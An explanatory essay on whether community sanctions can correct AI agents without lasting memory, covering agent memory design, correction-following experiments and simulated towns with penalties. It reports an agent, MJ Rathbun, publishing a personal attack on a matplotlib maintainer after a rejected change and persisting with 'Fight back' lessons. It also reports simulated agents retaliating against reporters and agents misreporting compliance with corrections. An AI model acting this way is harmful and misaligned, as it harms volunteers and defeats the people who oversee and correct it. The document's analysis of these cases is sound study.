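# Community sanctions against AI agents without persistent identity or memory

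## How communities correct their members, and the parts of an AI agent

A community sanction is a penalty that a group imposes on someone who breaks its rules, from a rebuke to a permanent ban. Volunteer communities rely on these penalties because they have few other ways to enforce their rules. Wikipedia and the typical open-source software project (one whose code anyone may read and offer to change) don't pay their contributors, so they can't dock wages. A member stands to lose an account, the history of work under that account's name, and the good opinion of other members.

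AI agents now take part in the same communities. An AI agent is a language model run in software that lets it take a series of actions, such as editing pages or submitting code. Whether a penalty meant for people can correct an agent depends on the steps by which it affects a person and on what each step could act on in an agent.

### What a sanction does to a person

Communities usually rebuke a member in a private message. freedesktop.org, which hosts open-source projects, gives maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) a template for this message in its *Guidelines for Project Maintainer moderation*. The maintainer picks a word for the behaviour, such as "disruptive", points the contributor to the code of conduct they agreed to when they signed up, and mentions a temporary ban if nothing improves. Under Creative Commons' *Codes of Conduct Enforcement*, the message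 also explains why the behaviour was wrong, and community leaders may ask for a public apology. Further trouble moves the offender up a ladder of penalties, first to a period without contact with the people involved and then to a temporary ban. Mozilla's *Responses & Consequences*, a guide for people who run such communities, encourages escalating penalties and notes that many projects use a ladder to make the escalation visible.

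Wikipedia distinguishes a ban, which withdraws a person's permission to edit, from a block, which technically prevents an account or internet (IP) address from editing. Other communities tend to treat the two as one. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators (editors with extra powers) should educate and warn a user who acts in good faith before blocking them, must give a clear reason for a block, and may lengthen it if the problem recurs. Ordinary disruption typically brings a block of one day to a few days. The policy allows blocks to prevent damage, deter repetition and encourage better editing, but not as retribution. Administrators may lift a block early if the user agrees to desist and "appears to have learned from the matter".

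Reputation works without an administrator, because other members can look up what an account has done and decide how closely to check its next contribution. The record can also matter outside the community. According to the website of the Contributor Covenant, a ready-made code of conduct for open-source projects, many employers look at a candidate's track record in open source, and working from an anonymous account can make one harder to build. On Wikipedia, the log of past blocks also affects an editor's reputation. Administrators may not impose a very short block just to record a warning, since editors often see the practice as punitive and humiliating.

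Any of these penalties can have five effects, and with AI agents it matters a good deal which of them a community wants. A sanction tells the offender that an act broke a rule and that somebody noticed. It makes the offender suffer embarrassment, lost time or lost access. It removes the offender, temporarily or permanently. It warns onlookers that the same act would bring them the same trouble. And it states the rule, because a public decision in a real case shows members what is allowed more exactly than a general code can.

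A sanction can correct an offender only through the information it gives them and the penalty it imposes, because only these work through the offender's own later choices. Removing the offender is containment, which limits harm without changing how the offender is disposed to act, so it protects the community even if the offender learns nothing. The sanction also influences everyone else by warning them and restating the rule. A community can therefore have good reason to ban an agent even if no ban will correct it.

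The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared long-lived systems for sharing fisheries, forests, irrigation water and pasture with systems that had failed, and drew out eight design principles. They include clear boundaries around who may use the resource, monitors who answer to the users, and graduated sanctions, which start low and depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. Ostrom (2009) recalls in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* that the low start puzzled her. She had learned the economics of crime during fifteen years of research on policing, and in that theory the penalty, discounted by the odds of getting caught, must outweigh the gain from the offence. Yet in many self-governing systems the first penalty was too small to affect that calculation. She came to see it as a way to inform users, who may have broken the rule by mistake or in a bad season.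 They learn from a token penalty that somebody noticed, that monitors would presumably notice others too, and that the group still trusts them. If nobody responds to the breach, people who cooperate only as long as others do may begin to give up. Michael Cox, a graduate student, coded 33 studies that evaluated the eight principles, and 24 of them supported the principles moderately or strongly, though that count does not separate graduated sanctions from the other seven.

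A ladder of this kind requires the community to keep count of earlier offences and the offender to remember the first lesson when making the next decision. Recent practice in open source depends more on the offender's memory. Thousands of communities, including Linux, have adopted the Contributor Covenant, according to the nonprofit Organization for Ethical Source (2025), which in version 3.0 recast enforcement as repairing harm and finding safe ways to bring the offender back. One project's *Code of Conduct* copies the new ladder, and its repair for a first violation may be a private written apology, an acknowledgement of responsibility or a request to clarify what the community expects. A language model can write a faultless apology on demand, but whether the apology affects its later conduct depends on how the agent works.

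### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. The developer, the company that trained the model, set these weights during training, and ordinary use does not change them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the model as a "stateless inference engine", meaning that it turns the text it is given into more text and keeps nothing afterwards.

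The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold, makes it an agent. The survey uses θ for the model's weights and Σ for the scaffold, which it divides into four parts: the instructions (p), the memory and its rules for retrieval and updating (m), the tools, such as a web browser or a program that submits code (T), and the control logic for matters like scheduling and safety limits (g). The agent's behaviour depends on θ and Σ jointly. The operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, can therefore change its behaviour a good deal by rewriting p, without altering the developer's weights.

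A penalty could most easily have a lasting effect on an agent through its instructions and memory. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, describes instructions as defining an agent's role and limits, and memory as letting it draw on past interactions. A memory store is a set of files or a database that the agent reads at the start of a session and may rewrite. Many agents can now have one. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a count of 21 agent frameworks, or ready-made scaffolds, that support memory.

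An agent can store a note and still not act on it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) models the state of a scaffold as s = (C, M, π, D), where C is the context (the text now in front of the model), M is the content of the memory store, π is a set of policy flags and D is the documents the software has just retrieved. In the paper's example, a commitment to privacy is active if it appears in the instructions within C, in a document in D or as a flag in π. A commitment that is in M but never loaded does not affect the current decision, and the same would be true of a reprimand.

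Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define an instance as the model and its basic software set up for a particular user, with its own interaction history, tools and memory. They compare instances to running copies of a computer program, in that many can run at once and they may behave differently. An account, by contrast, is a name and login on a website. One instance may use several accounts, many instances may take turns using one account, and an account can remain after every instance that posted from it has ended.

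A community can see an account and its output. On Wikipedia, a few volunteers with special access can also look up IP addresses. Members cannot see the agent's weights, instructions, memory store or number of instances, and they often do not know who operates it. They may not even know that they are dealing with an AI. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. Nearly all of the 30 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a moderator who correctly guesses the model still knows very little about who is running the agent.

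A community has limited control over the parts of an AI agent. It fully controls only the account, which it can switch off at will but which plays no part in the agent's decisions. It can post a rebuke on a page that the agent's software will fetch for the instance to read, and if the instance then makes a note, some of the rebuke's words end up in the memory store. It can also write to the operator if it knows who that is. But normally only the operator can change the instructions, and the weights change only when somebody, usually the developer, retrains the model.

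### Four conditions for correction

For a sanction to correct anyone, four things have to hold, and a break in any of them is enough to spoil the rest.

The community must trace the act to a bearer, the person or thing that will take the penalty and has some control over the conduct. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never improve Betty's behavior. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything, and only punishing both will work. The right target therefore depends on whose goals the act served, which can be very hard to establish with AI agents. In another example, a household's agent launches seventeen copies of itself and works with models from other companies,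 and it is unclear whether the copies and the original are one actor or eighteen. The paper distinguishes thin identity, a link from an act to a human who answers for it, from thick identity, a boundary around an AI agent with stable and coherent goals of its own. A community needs only thin identity to correct an operator.

The bearer must also still exist when it next has the chance to commit the same offence. People normally do, but an instance may exist for only a single task. Arbel and colleagues note that even an agent that lasts may have its weights, instructions and context replaced one after another until it is unclear whether the original agent still exists. A memory store helps, but perhaps not enough. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that memory, tools and planning modules make an agent much more robust but do not fully stabilise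 its identity.

Next, the penalty must change the agent's later decisions. Information about the penalty has to be in the agent's context when it next decides, and the agent has to give that information weight. Arbel and colleagues are optimistic about the second condition. They argue that a competent goal-directed system, conscious or not, will refrain from an act if it learns that the penalty would on balance set back its goal. That seems right for an agent whose aims extend past the present task, but a ban next week does not set back the goal of an agent whose only aim is to get a single change accepted today.

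Finally, return under a new name must be costly. The reasoning is the ordinary arithmetic of deterrence with one term added. Let B be the gain from a breach, q the chance of getting caught, L the loss from staying and bearing the penalty, and K the cost of starting again under a new name, including any standing left behind. An offender who is free to choose will take the cheaper way out, so the penalty deters only if

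q × min(L, K) > B.

When K is close to zero, a harsher penalty makes no difference because nobody stays to bear it. Ostrom's token first penalty is odd under this formula, because L is so small that the inequality fails. The penalty therefore has to work by conveying information.

Human members don't always meet these conditions either, and Wikipedia's blocking policy provides for such cases, mostly without trying to teach the member. When many people share an account's password, no single person is behind the account, and administrators may block it without warning, usually indefinitely. They may do the same to a bot (an automated editing program) that runs without approval or appears to malfunction. An IP address may pass from one person to another, so blocks on it tend to be short to avoid affecting the next user. Administrators need not warn people who act in bad faith, since a warning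 is unlikely to change their behavior. If a blocked user returns with a second account, administrators block that account too.

The familiar sanctions differ in how much they rely on each of the four conditions. The ban has two rows in the table below because keeping someone out requires less than changing them.

| Sanction | Act traced to a bearer | Bearer persists | Penalty alters later decisions | New name is costly |
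|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuke | Needed | Needed | Needed, mainly through information | Matters little until a higher rung depends on the count |
| Ban, to keep out | The right account is enough | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Ban, to correct | Needed | Needed | Needed, through the wish to return | Needed |
| Lost reputation, to correct | Needed | Needed | Needed, through the wish for future trust | Needed |

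The bearer in the table can be the AI's operator instead of the AI. An operator who reads a complaint, is bothered by it and rewrites the instructions has a memory and something to lose, as human bearers usually do. But the operator can be hard to find, because agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, and some online services can attribute an agent's actions only to a pseudonymous user. The agent's own account is visible, but it is unclear what lasting effect, if any, a rebuke has on the agent once the session ends.

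## What a rebuke changes in an agent without lasting memory

A maintainer's rebuke of an AI agent is a few lines of text on a web page. Whether the agent behaves differently a week later depends on where the text goes next, and the text can be lost at several points. OpenClaw, free software that people use to run agents on their own computers, is a convenient example because its documentation is public and the agent that attacked a volunteer maintainer in February 2026 ran on it.

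### From the web page to the next session

A rebuke can affect the agent only after its software fetches the page and puts the rebuke into the model's context. The rebuke can work quite well while it stays there. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives the example of a security analyst whose agent improves over a session as corrections accumulate, then makes the same mistakes the next day with the same confidence.

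Even within one session, the rebuke may not last. When a long session nears the context's maximum length, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. A summary of three days' work could easily leave out one stranger's complaint. VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass*, a guide by one of the software's maintainers, warns that instructions typed in conversation don't survive compaction, while rules in files do.

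A rebuke therefore lasts only if it gets into a file. According to OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), its documentation as of January, the model "remembers" only what it writes to disk. OpenClaw also advised users to ask the bot to write down anything they wanted it to remember, and the software prompted the model to save lasting notes shortly before compaction. The model largely decides what counts as lasting. A maintainer can ask an agent to record a rebuke but cannot check that it did.

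Whether the agent sees a rebuke in later sessions also depends on which file it records the rebuke in. OpenClaw now loads a long-term memory file at the start of a session, and a fresh session also loads the dated notes for today and yesterday. A rebuke recorded only in Monday's notes will load on Monday and Tuesday, but from Wednesday the agent will see it only if it searches for it. The long-term file is safer, but in the January version it loaded only in private sessions with the user, so an agent in a community's group chat would have acted without it.

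An agent that has saved a rebuke in its notes may drop it when it rewrites its files. The operator may also respawn the agent, which means starting a fresh instance after someone has stopped or banned the old one, and may give the new instance an empty memory store. If the account stays the same, the community won't notice the difference. A note saved by one instance doesn't reach other instances unless the operator has set them up to share files. The model's weights stay the same however many people complain.

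Researchers are working on an exception to that last point. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) introduces *Self-Direction*, a method in which an agent reviews a failed attempt, extracts a lesson and trains it into a small add-on set of weights that it keeps for later use. The feedback may come from a user or from the task itself. In tests on coding, web search and other work, the add-ons prevented repeated mistakes when the agents faced a task again. The tests used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An operator would have to choose to install such a system.

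Common software can keep notes for months, so agents in late 2026 should not be called memoryless, although Vahdat and Vaezipoor still describe them that way in November. It is hard to know how many running agents keep such notes, because operators rarely publish their settings. Vahdat and Vaezipoor seem right in their narrower complaint that memory systems mostly handle facts, such as a user's preferred version of Python, and handle corrections to behaviour badly.

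### Whether a stored correction changes conduct

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act on a saved correction once it has been loaded. They examined 32 very long transcripts of people working with coding agents and found 142 records of an agent going against a user's correction. From these they built 19 tasks with 29 checks, on matters like cleaning up after a job. They removed the relevant preference from each task's wording and varied what six models could see of past corrections.

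| What the agent had to go on | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus software that checks the work against them | 70.1% |

A little arithmetic separates the two ways a rebuke can fail. Let *a* be the share of later tasks in which the correction reaches the agent's context, *c*₁ the rate of compliance when it does, and *c*₀ the rate when it doesn't. The correction then raises compliance by

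*a* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀).

With all the rules in view, the second factor is 55.0 − 31.6, or 23.4 percentage points. Without the checker, perfect recall could have added at most that much here. Mem0 added 10.9 points, about what it would add if the right correction reached the agent a little under half the time, though some of the shortfall may come from how Mem0 stores its notes.

Agents failed in ways familiar from human colleagues. They acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in their plans, and then handed in work that broke it. Sometimes they recognised the preference but treated it as secondary to finishing the job. An agent's acknowledgement of a rebuke is therefore poor evidence that it will comply. The last row of the table is also less encouraging than it looks, because part of the gain may come from the checker, which is closer to supervision than to learning.

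In a larger test, simulated users corrected the agents during some tasks and gave no corrections on later ones. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke all the applicable preferences without memory, 93.0% with Mem0, and 39.2% with TellOnce, which turns corrections into rules and checks. Its task scores barely changed, so it could evidently have followed the preferences without doing the work any worse.

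The wording of the note also matters. Vahdat and Vaezipoor built 71 scenarios in which an agent received corrections while working on one company and then had to apply them to another. Compliance was 12–15% with memory systems designed for facts and 55% with a search through raw records of past sessions. It reached 95% with a system that rewrote corrections as short commands and supplied each one just before the relevant step. The same researchers designed that system and the test, so the 95% figure is probably too high. An intermediate version of the system gave the agent commands compiled from its own failed tool calls, along with human corrections in their original wording. The agent reliably followed the commands but often ignored the corrections.

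Communities write rebukes for people. A good rebuke, like the templates in the previous section, is considerate and explains its reasons, but these agents tended to overlook raw corrections of that kind. Rebukes also focus on what the offender should not have done. Vo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair*, gave an agent a memory of both successful corrections and failed attempts, and found that the memory of failures helped only modestly. If that carries over from repairing errors to social conduct, a maintainer would do better to write "ask in the thread before opening a request" than to explain at length why the last request was unwelcome.

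All of these figures probably overstate how well a community's corrections would work, because the first two experiments tested corrections from the agent's own users. TellOnce accepts a new rule only if it can ground the rule in the user's words. When two people's corrections conflict, Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system gives priority to those from whoever set the task. An agent built this way would follow its operator over a maintainer whenever they disagreed. Neither experiment attached a penalty to a correction, though some experiments with simulated agents do.

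### The matplotlib case

matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents, in response to which the maintainers required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

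On 10 February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change from its account, crabby-rathbun. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves the text of the request, which proposed swapping one function for a faster one and cited benchmarks in which this cut running time by 24 to 36 percent. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. He had set the task aside for beginners and had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken.

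The agent then researched Shambaugh's contributions and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". It posted the link under the closed request.

Shambaugh's reply there was a typical first-level rebuke. He explained the policy, called the attack wholly inappropriate, and pointed to the public guidelines that the agent should have read. He added that such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off, and that whoever deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct. The agent apologised in the thread and in a new blog post. It was still sending code to other projects when Shambaugh published his first account of the affair on 12 February.

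There is some evidence that the rebuke changed the agent's behaviour. The agent apologised within about a day, and Shambaugh notes that it carried out no other attacks. But it left the attack online after apologising for it, which a contrite person would be unlikely to do. A prompt apology also doesn't require lasting memory. Activity records that Shambaugh assembled with a reader's help show the agent working almost without a break for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the request, the attack and the apology all fall within that period. One attack followed by none also shows little, because nobody knows how often the agent would have attacked someone without criticism. Its continued submissions are weaker evidence against a change than they may seem, because matplotlib's rule did not bind other projects.

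In a second post about the dispute, the agent listed what it had learned, including that "Gatekeeping is real" and that it should "Fight back". It is not publicly known whether the agent also saved these lines to its memory files. If it did, its next session would have started with a grievance instead of a correction. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their own stored experience, describes how hard it is to undo a bad lesson. Deleting the lesson from the store does not revise the records of what the agent did under its influence, or remove further lessons that the agent drew from those records.

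About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously with an account that can't be verified. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case as it unfolded, points out that it's trivial to prompt a bot into this sort of behaviour while staying in full control.

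The operator described MJ Rathbun as a "social experiment" that got very little supervision. When the agent reported a comment from another project, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies, so the agent had no single set of weights that could have stored a lesson, and any continuity it had came from its files.

One of these, SOUL.md, set out the agent's character, and the operator published a copy. It includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh" and "These files *are* your memory", and tells the agent to read and update the files because that is how it persists. It also includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Push back when necessary". Either the operator or the agent may have added these. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" appeared.

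When the agent passed on the negative reaction to its attack, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". "That was it," the operator adds. The only correction from the one person with full control over the agent was therefore a chat message, which VelvetShark warns is lost in compaction. The advice to push back was in the file that defined the agent's character, which the agent was supposed to read every time it started. The published copy of that file doesn't mention maintainers, the attack, the rebuke or the apology, though the agent may have kept notes elsewhere.

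A later comment from the agent, reported by Shambaugh, complicates this a little. The agent mentioned guidance, which it said came after the incident, to work things out with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the units of text that models process and that companies generally charge for). Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment, which also implied that the agent had deployed itself. The agent also asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", meaning a line in its instructions. An operator can do quite a lot. This one could have removed "Don't stand down", required approval for blog posts, or taken away the agent's access to GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code.

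Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account stopped posting. If the operator did switch the agent off, that stopped its behavior without correcting it, and anyone who loaded the same files under a new account name would get much the same agent.

### Rebukes written for other agents

Shambaugh says he wrote his reply to MJ Rathbun "mostly for future agents who crawl that page". He hadn't expected to reform MJ Rathbun itself. On this view, onlookers can learn from a rebuke even if its target forgets it.

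For that to work, a later agent has to open the page. An agent working on a different matplotlib bug has little reason to read a closed request about array functions, and in his four posts on the affair, Shambaugh mentions no agent that changed course after reading his reply. He soon described the effort of teaching newcomers as "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". His blog also blocked AI agents, and he spent some time trying to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. The news site Ars Technica then published quotes attributed to him that he had never written. He guessed that the reporters' chatbot had failed to open his page and made something up, and the site later admitted that AI had generated the quotes.

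Agents can also find the other side of the story. The attack stayed public, and about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with MJ Rathbun, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. An agent that comes across the dispute may find MJ Rathbun's version first, or prefer it to the maintainer's.

Instruction files are a better way to reach agents that remember nothing. Many software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that coding agents load when they start work on the code. A maintainer can turn a rebuke into a line in this file, and every fresh instance that loads it will have the rule in its context. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) puts the number of public GitHub projects with such a file at over 60,000. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular projects that found instructions for agents in 26.3% of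 them.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* examined records of agents at work and found that they followed the files' instructions well and tested their code more thoroughly as a result, although the files did not significantly improve their success at the tasks. This effect may fade, since *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports McMillan's finding that agents follow such instructions less closely as a session goes on.

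These studies mostly concern technical instructions, because that's mostly what the files contain. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, analysed 2,303 of these files and found test procedures in 75.9% and implementation details in 70.8%, but few guardrails on matters like security. The studies don't test whether an agent would follow a line such as "do not argue with a maintainer who closes your request" if its operator had told it "Don't stand down". An instruction file also reaches only agents whose software loads it, and covers only the project that posted it. MJ Rathbun moved between projects and would have needed the same line in each.

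The remaining way a rebuke could have an effect is by changing the weights of a later model. Companies collect public web pages to train new models, and web.dev's *Introduction to agents*, a guide for website developers, notes that the collected text often ends up in open datasets such as Common Crawl. A rebuke posted in 2026 could therefore be in the training data of a model released in 2027. This would at least avoid the memory problem, because every instance of the new model would have the lesson.

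But that shows only that a model may train on the rebuke. No experiment has traced a change in an agent's conduct to a rebuke. A single exchange is a tiny share of a training set, which could just as easily include MJ Rathbun's attack and the comments that supported it. The developer also chooses which text to keep and which behaviour to reward in later stages of training. A maintainer who hopes to influence future models this way has no say in either decision and would wait months to see any result.

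## Whether agents that remember a punishment respond to it

An agent can know it was punished for breaking a rule and still break it again. Researchers have mostly studied this in simulations, where agents can report, fine or shun one another and the software records what they do next.

### A town of ten agents

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town in which ten agents, all using the same Grok model, could commit crimes and report them. They rebuilt the town from a simulation in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). The original town had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect. In the Grok version, all ten agents died within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if somebody enforced the rules, and chose Grok because it was the hardest case.

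Every game hour, each living agent took a turn, using any of 39 tools to do things like move, talk, vote or work. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. A punch or an intimidation earned the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that set an agent's pay for work. In towns with sanctions, a victim or witness could report the crime, and if the report was proven, the offender immediately lost 210 points.

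Some towns relied on witnesses, and the software decided by chance whether a report was proven. It used the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar offences, so a report of intimidation succeeded 48.6% of the time and a report of arson 6.5%. In other towns, every action left a digitally signed entry in a shared record, and every true report of a crime succeeded. The agents' instructions correctly stated which system applied.

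The agents in the original simulation have three kinds of memory. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that their own agents could read their sanctions, but do not describe what those agents remembered.

At first, agents could report a crime only by walking to the police station, and few did. The researchers then reran the towns with sanctions, letting agents report from anywhere. The table shows totals across five runs for each setting, with one agent, Anchor, counted separately from the other nine.

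| Where agents could report | Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station (three-day runs) | None | 152 | 39 | 0 of 3 |
| Police station | Sanctions, witnesses | 249 | 18 | 17 of 43 |
| Police station | Sanctions, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 of 11 |
| Police station | Software refuses crimes | 0 | 0 | No reports |
| Anywhere (two-day runs) | Sanctions, witnesses | 126 | 28 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
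| Anywhere | Sanctions, signed record | 107 | 11 | 36 of 39 (92%) |

### The agent that kept offending

The character profile in Anchor's instructions included a directive to "manufacture productive conflict" and a mention of "physical confrontations". When agents could report from anywhere, Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the median time to the offender's next crime was one game hour, the length of a single turn. Only eight of the 57 sanctions were followed by no further crime by the same agent, and seven of those came just before a run ended.

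The agents' apparent complete indifference to punishment is hard to interpret because the penalties were too weak to deter a calculating offender. In the deterrence formula given earlier, the gain B was 80 points and the loss L was 210, so an offender should stop only if the chance of getting caught is above 80/210, or about 38%. Agents reported about a third of crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimated that an intimidation carried an expected loss of about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Both are below the 80-point gain, so an agent that understood its penalties perfectly could have kept offending.

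Anchor doesn't seem to have been making this calculation, though. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict, which its profile called for. The researchers also ran some towns in which Influence had no effect, so that an offender had less to gain and less to lose. In three of six matched pairs, these towns had less crime than the towns where Influence counted, and in the other three they had more.

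The other nine agents give some evidence that the threat of punishment can deter crime. When crimes could be reported only at the police station, the nine committed 18 crimes with witnesses and 9 with the signed record, compared with 39 without enforcement. The drop from 39 to 18 may not mean much, because they committed 28 crimes in the shorter runs with witnesses and reporting from anywhere, or 2.8 a day, compared with 2.6 a day without enforcement. The signed record's advantage over witnesses is more convincing because it appeared in both sets of runs.

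The nine agents can't have learned much from being punished themselves. When agents could report from anywhere, only three of the 57 sanctions fell on agents other than Anchor. Either they saw Anchor being punished or, more simply, they read in their instructions that "a reported crime is always proven". Agents in the towns with witnesses read only that a report "may be proven". Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. If the announcement caused most of the effect, a community might get much of the benefit by putting a clear statement about enforcement where agents will load it.

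Total crime was higher with sanctions (267 and 260 crimes) than without them (191) in the runs that allow the comparison. Anchor accounts for all of the increase. This is weak evidence that punishment provoked it, because crime varied enormously between runs under identical rules. In the towns with the signed record, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123.

### Crimes against agents who report

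Reporting a crime could also make an agent a target. When agents could report only at the police station, offenders in the towns with witnesses committed 28 crimes against agents who had reported them. Offenders in the towns with the signed record committed 33, 25 of them in a single run. When agents could report from anywhere, the figures were 15 and 17.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues call these crimes against reporters retribution, but some may be coincidence. Anchor had only nine possible victims, so if it chose them at random, each would suffer about 11% of its crimes. Crimes against reporters made up between 10% and 14% of all crimes in the four settings. These counts include only crimes committed after a proven report, so retribution is more likely than the percentages suggest, but a town may also have had several reporters, which would raise the share expected by chance. Maintainers have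 reason to take the risk seriously even without the simulation, since MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh over something as mild as a closed request.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found almost no retaliation in a game where agents could fine one another. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next ranged from −0.13 to 0.12. But the agents did not know who had fined them, and no one had told them to seek conflict.

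### Refusing the act in advance

Some towns used a simple form of containment, in which the software checked each action before it took effect and rejected the four crimes. Those towns had no crimes in any of eight runs. The software rejected 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor, which kept trying.

Refusal works only for acts that a rule can identify. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried a looser version that allowed a limited number of each crime. In one run, the agents used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. The software could not judge what a message meant, so agents could still insult or mislead their neighbours. Similarly, a community can block an account from submitting code, but it can't easily write a rule that allows fair criticism and rejects a smear.

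The party that runs the checks also has to be honest. In another experiment, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and had one organisation host the town and cheat. The host let Anchor, one of its own agents, commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. When each organisation checked the signed record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

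The agents of the two honest organisations did not adapt to the cheating host. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although no complaint had succeeded, and nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents. So Anchor and these agents all changed their behaviour little in response to what happened to them.

These findings rest on one model and three to five runs per setting, so the researchers did no significance tests. A single profile produced most of the crime, and the crimes were moves in a game. Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind the signed record, and all three designed the system of rules that refused crimes, so they have an interest in the finding that sanctions fail and refusal works. However, they registered their hypotheses and methods before the main runs and published every run, including those that contradicted their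 predictions.

### Fines and reputations in games

Economists study punishment with the public-goods game, and researchers have given versions of it to language models. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows and everyone shares it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own tokens and still taking a share of the pot. People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. If they can pay to fine one another, contributions tend to stay steady or rise.

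Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. In every round, each agent first joined either a group with no sanctions or a group whose members could pay one token to take three from another member, or to give another member one. In a group of *n* agents, one that contributed *c* tokens then received, before any sanctions,

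(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (the group's total contributions) / *n*.

When all seven agents joined the same group, each got back only about 0.23 tokens for every token it put in the pot. Unlike Anchor, these agents had no stated goal.

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that human players averaged in an earlier experiment, and it chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, contributed 5.4 tokens and chose that group 28% of the time. Its output in one round stated that giving nothing maximised its own payoff. Other reasoning models cooperated more than o1-mini but less than models without this training.

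The ordinary models rarely punished. Human players punished 1.66 times for every reward, while Llama punished 0.06 times and GPT-4o practically never did. These models may have cooperated because they could be fined, or they may have been cooperative anyway and preferred a group that let them give rewards. The experiment doesn't show which, and its main results don't measure how agents behaved after being fined.

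An earlier experiment has the same gap. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents donated to partners they would never meet again, and each donation doubled in value. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. When donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy a partner's, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up richer over ten generations than without this option, groups on Gemini 1.5 Flash ended up much poorer, and groups on GPT-4o barely changed. Claude used the punishment in 0.06% of encounters and Gemini in 14.29%. Any learning happened across generations, through the survivors' strategies, and no agent had to change its own behavior after being punished.

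Teo's experiment is closer to a direct test. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with and without fines, using six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model. Fines raise human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20. With fines, the agents contributed less at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Calling the fine a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. In three of the six sizes, the agents that contributed more also received more fines, so an agent learning from these fines would learn to contribute less. Qwen 2.5 is now an old model, and the paper is one researcher's working draft.

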